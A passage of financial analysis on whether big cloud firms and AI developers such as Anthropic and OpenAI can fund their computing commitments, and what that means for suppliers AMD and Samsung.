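The contracts make a sudden collapse like the one in 2022 less likely before 2028. They offer much less protection to the plants Samsung is only starting to build.

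### Whether the buyers can pay

The largest cloud companies are very profitable, but their capital spending has caught up with the cash they generate. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned a combined $505 billion or so of capital expenditure for the year, using the midpoint of each company's range. Their operations generated about $420 billion in cash in 2025. They could cover the gap with savings, borrowing and growth. Any of them could also cut back without endangering its main business, which is reassuring for creditors but leaves suppliers at risk of losing orders.

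After years of buying back its own shares, Meta offered new ones in October, a sign of how much the spending has changed these companies. AMD, one of Meta's chip suppliers, bought $1 billion of them. The sum is small next to Meta's budget, and Meta would surely have found another buyer. Still, AMD's purchase is weaker evidence of Meta's prospects than a pension fund's would be, because AMD also wants Meta's orders.

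The AI developers depend much more on growth. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The loss is only about 3% of revenue, so the business as it stands comes close to covering its costs. Its commitments are the difficulty. Anthropic has promised about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which is

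895 ÷ (17 × 4) ≈ 13 years

of revenue at the current rate. If its revenue quadrupled, the commitments would equal a little over three years' worth. That is a lot to ask, but Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September. Growth from one quarter to the next has since slowed from about 144% to 47%, which is still extremely fast.

OpenAI's commitments were even larger relative to its size. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that they came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its revenue was running at around $20 billion a year. Neither company can pay such sums from its present income, so both will need their revenue to keep rising quickly and investors to supply money until it covers the commitments.

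AMD's management partly acknowledges this. 东方财富网's summary of the November call lists funding, power and building space as limits on how fast AMD's largest customers can expand. AMD is planning data-centre projects with its main customers well in advance, which helps with power and space. It can do less about funding, except by investing in those customers.

The risk is also less spread out than the number of customers suggests. Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are all running AMD's first Helios racks and, if Kim's guess is right, are also among Samsung's first five long-term memory customers. Microsoft and Oracle rent computing power to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google rent it to Anthropic, so part of what the cloud companies spend on chips depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay them. AMD and Samsung also own shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic ran short of money, AMD could lose orders and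 part of its $5 billion at the same time, and some of Samsung's memory customers would need less memory. Anthropic has published the prospectus for its initial public offering, so it will soon find out how much of its expansion other investors will fund.
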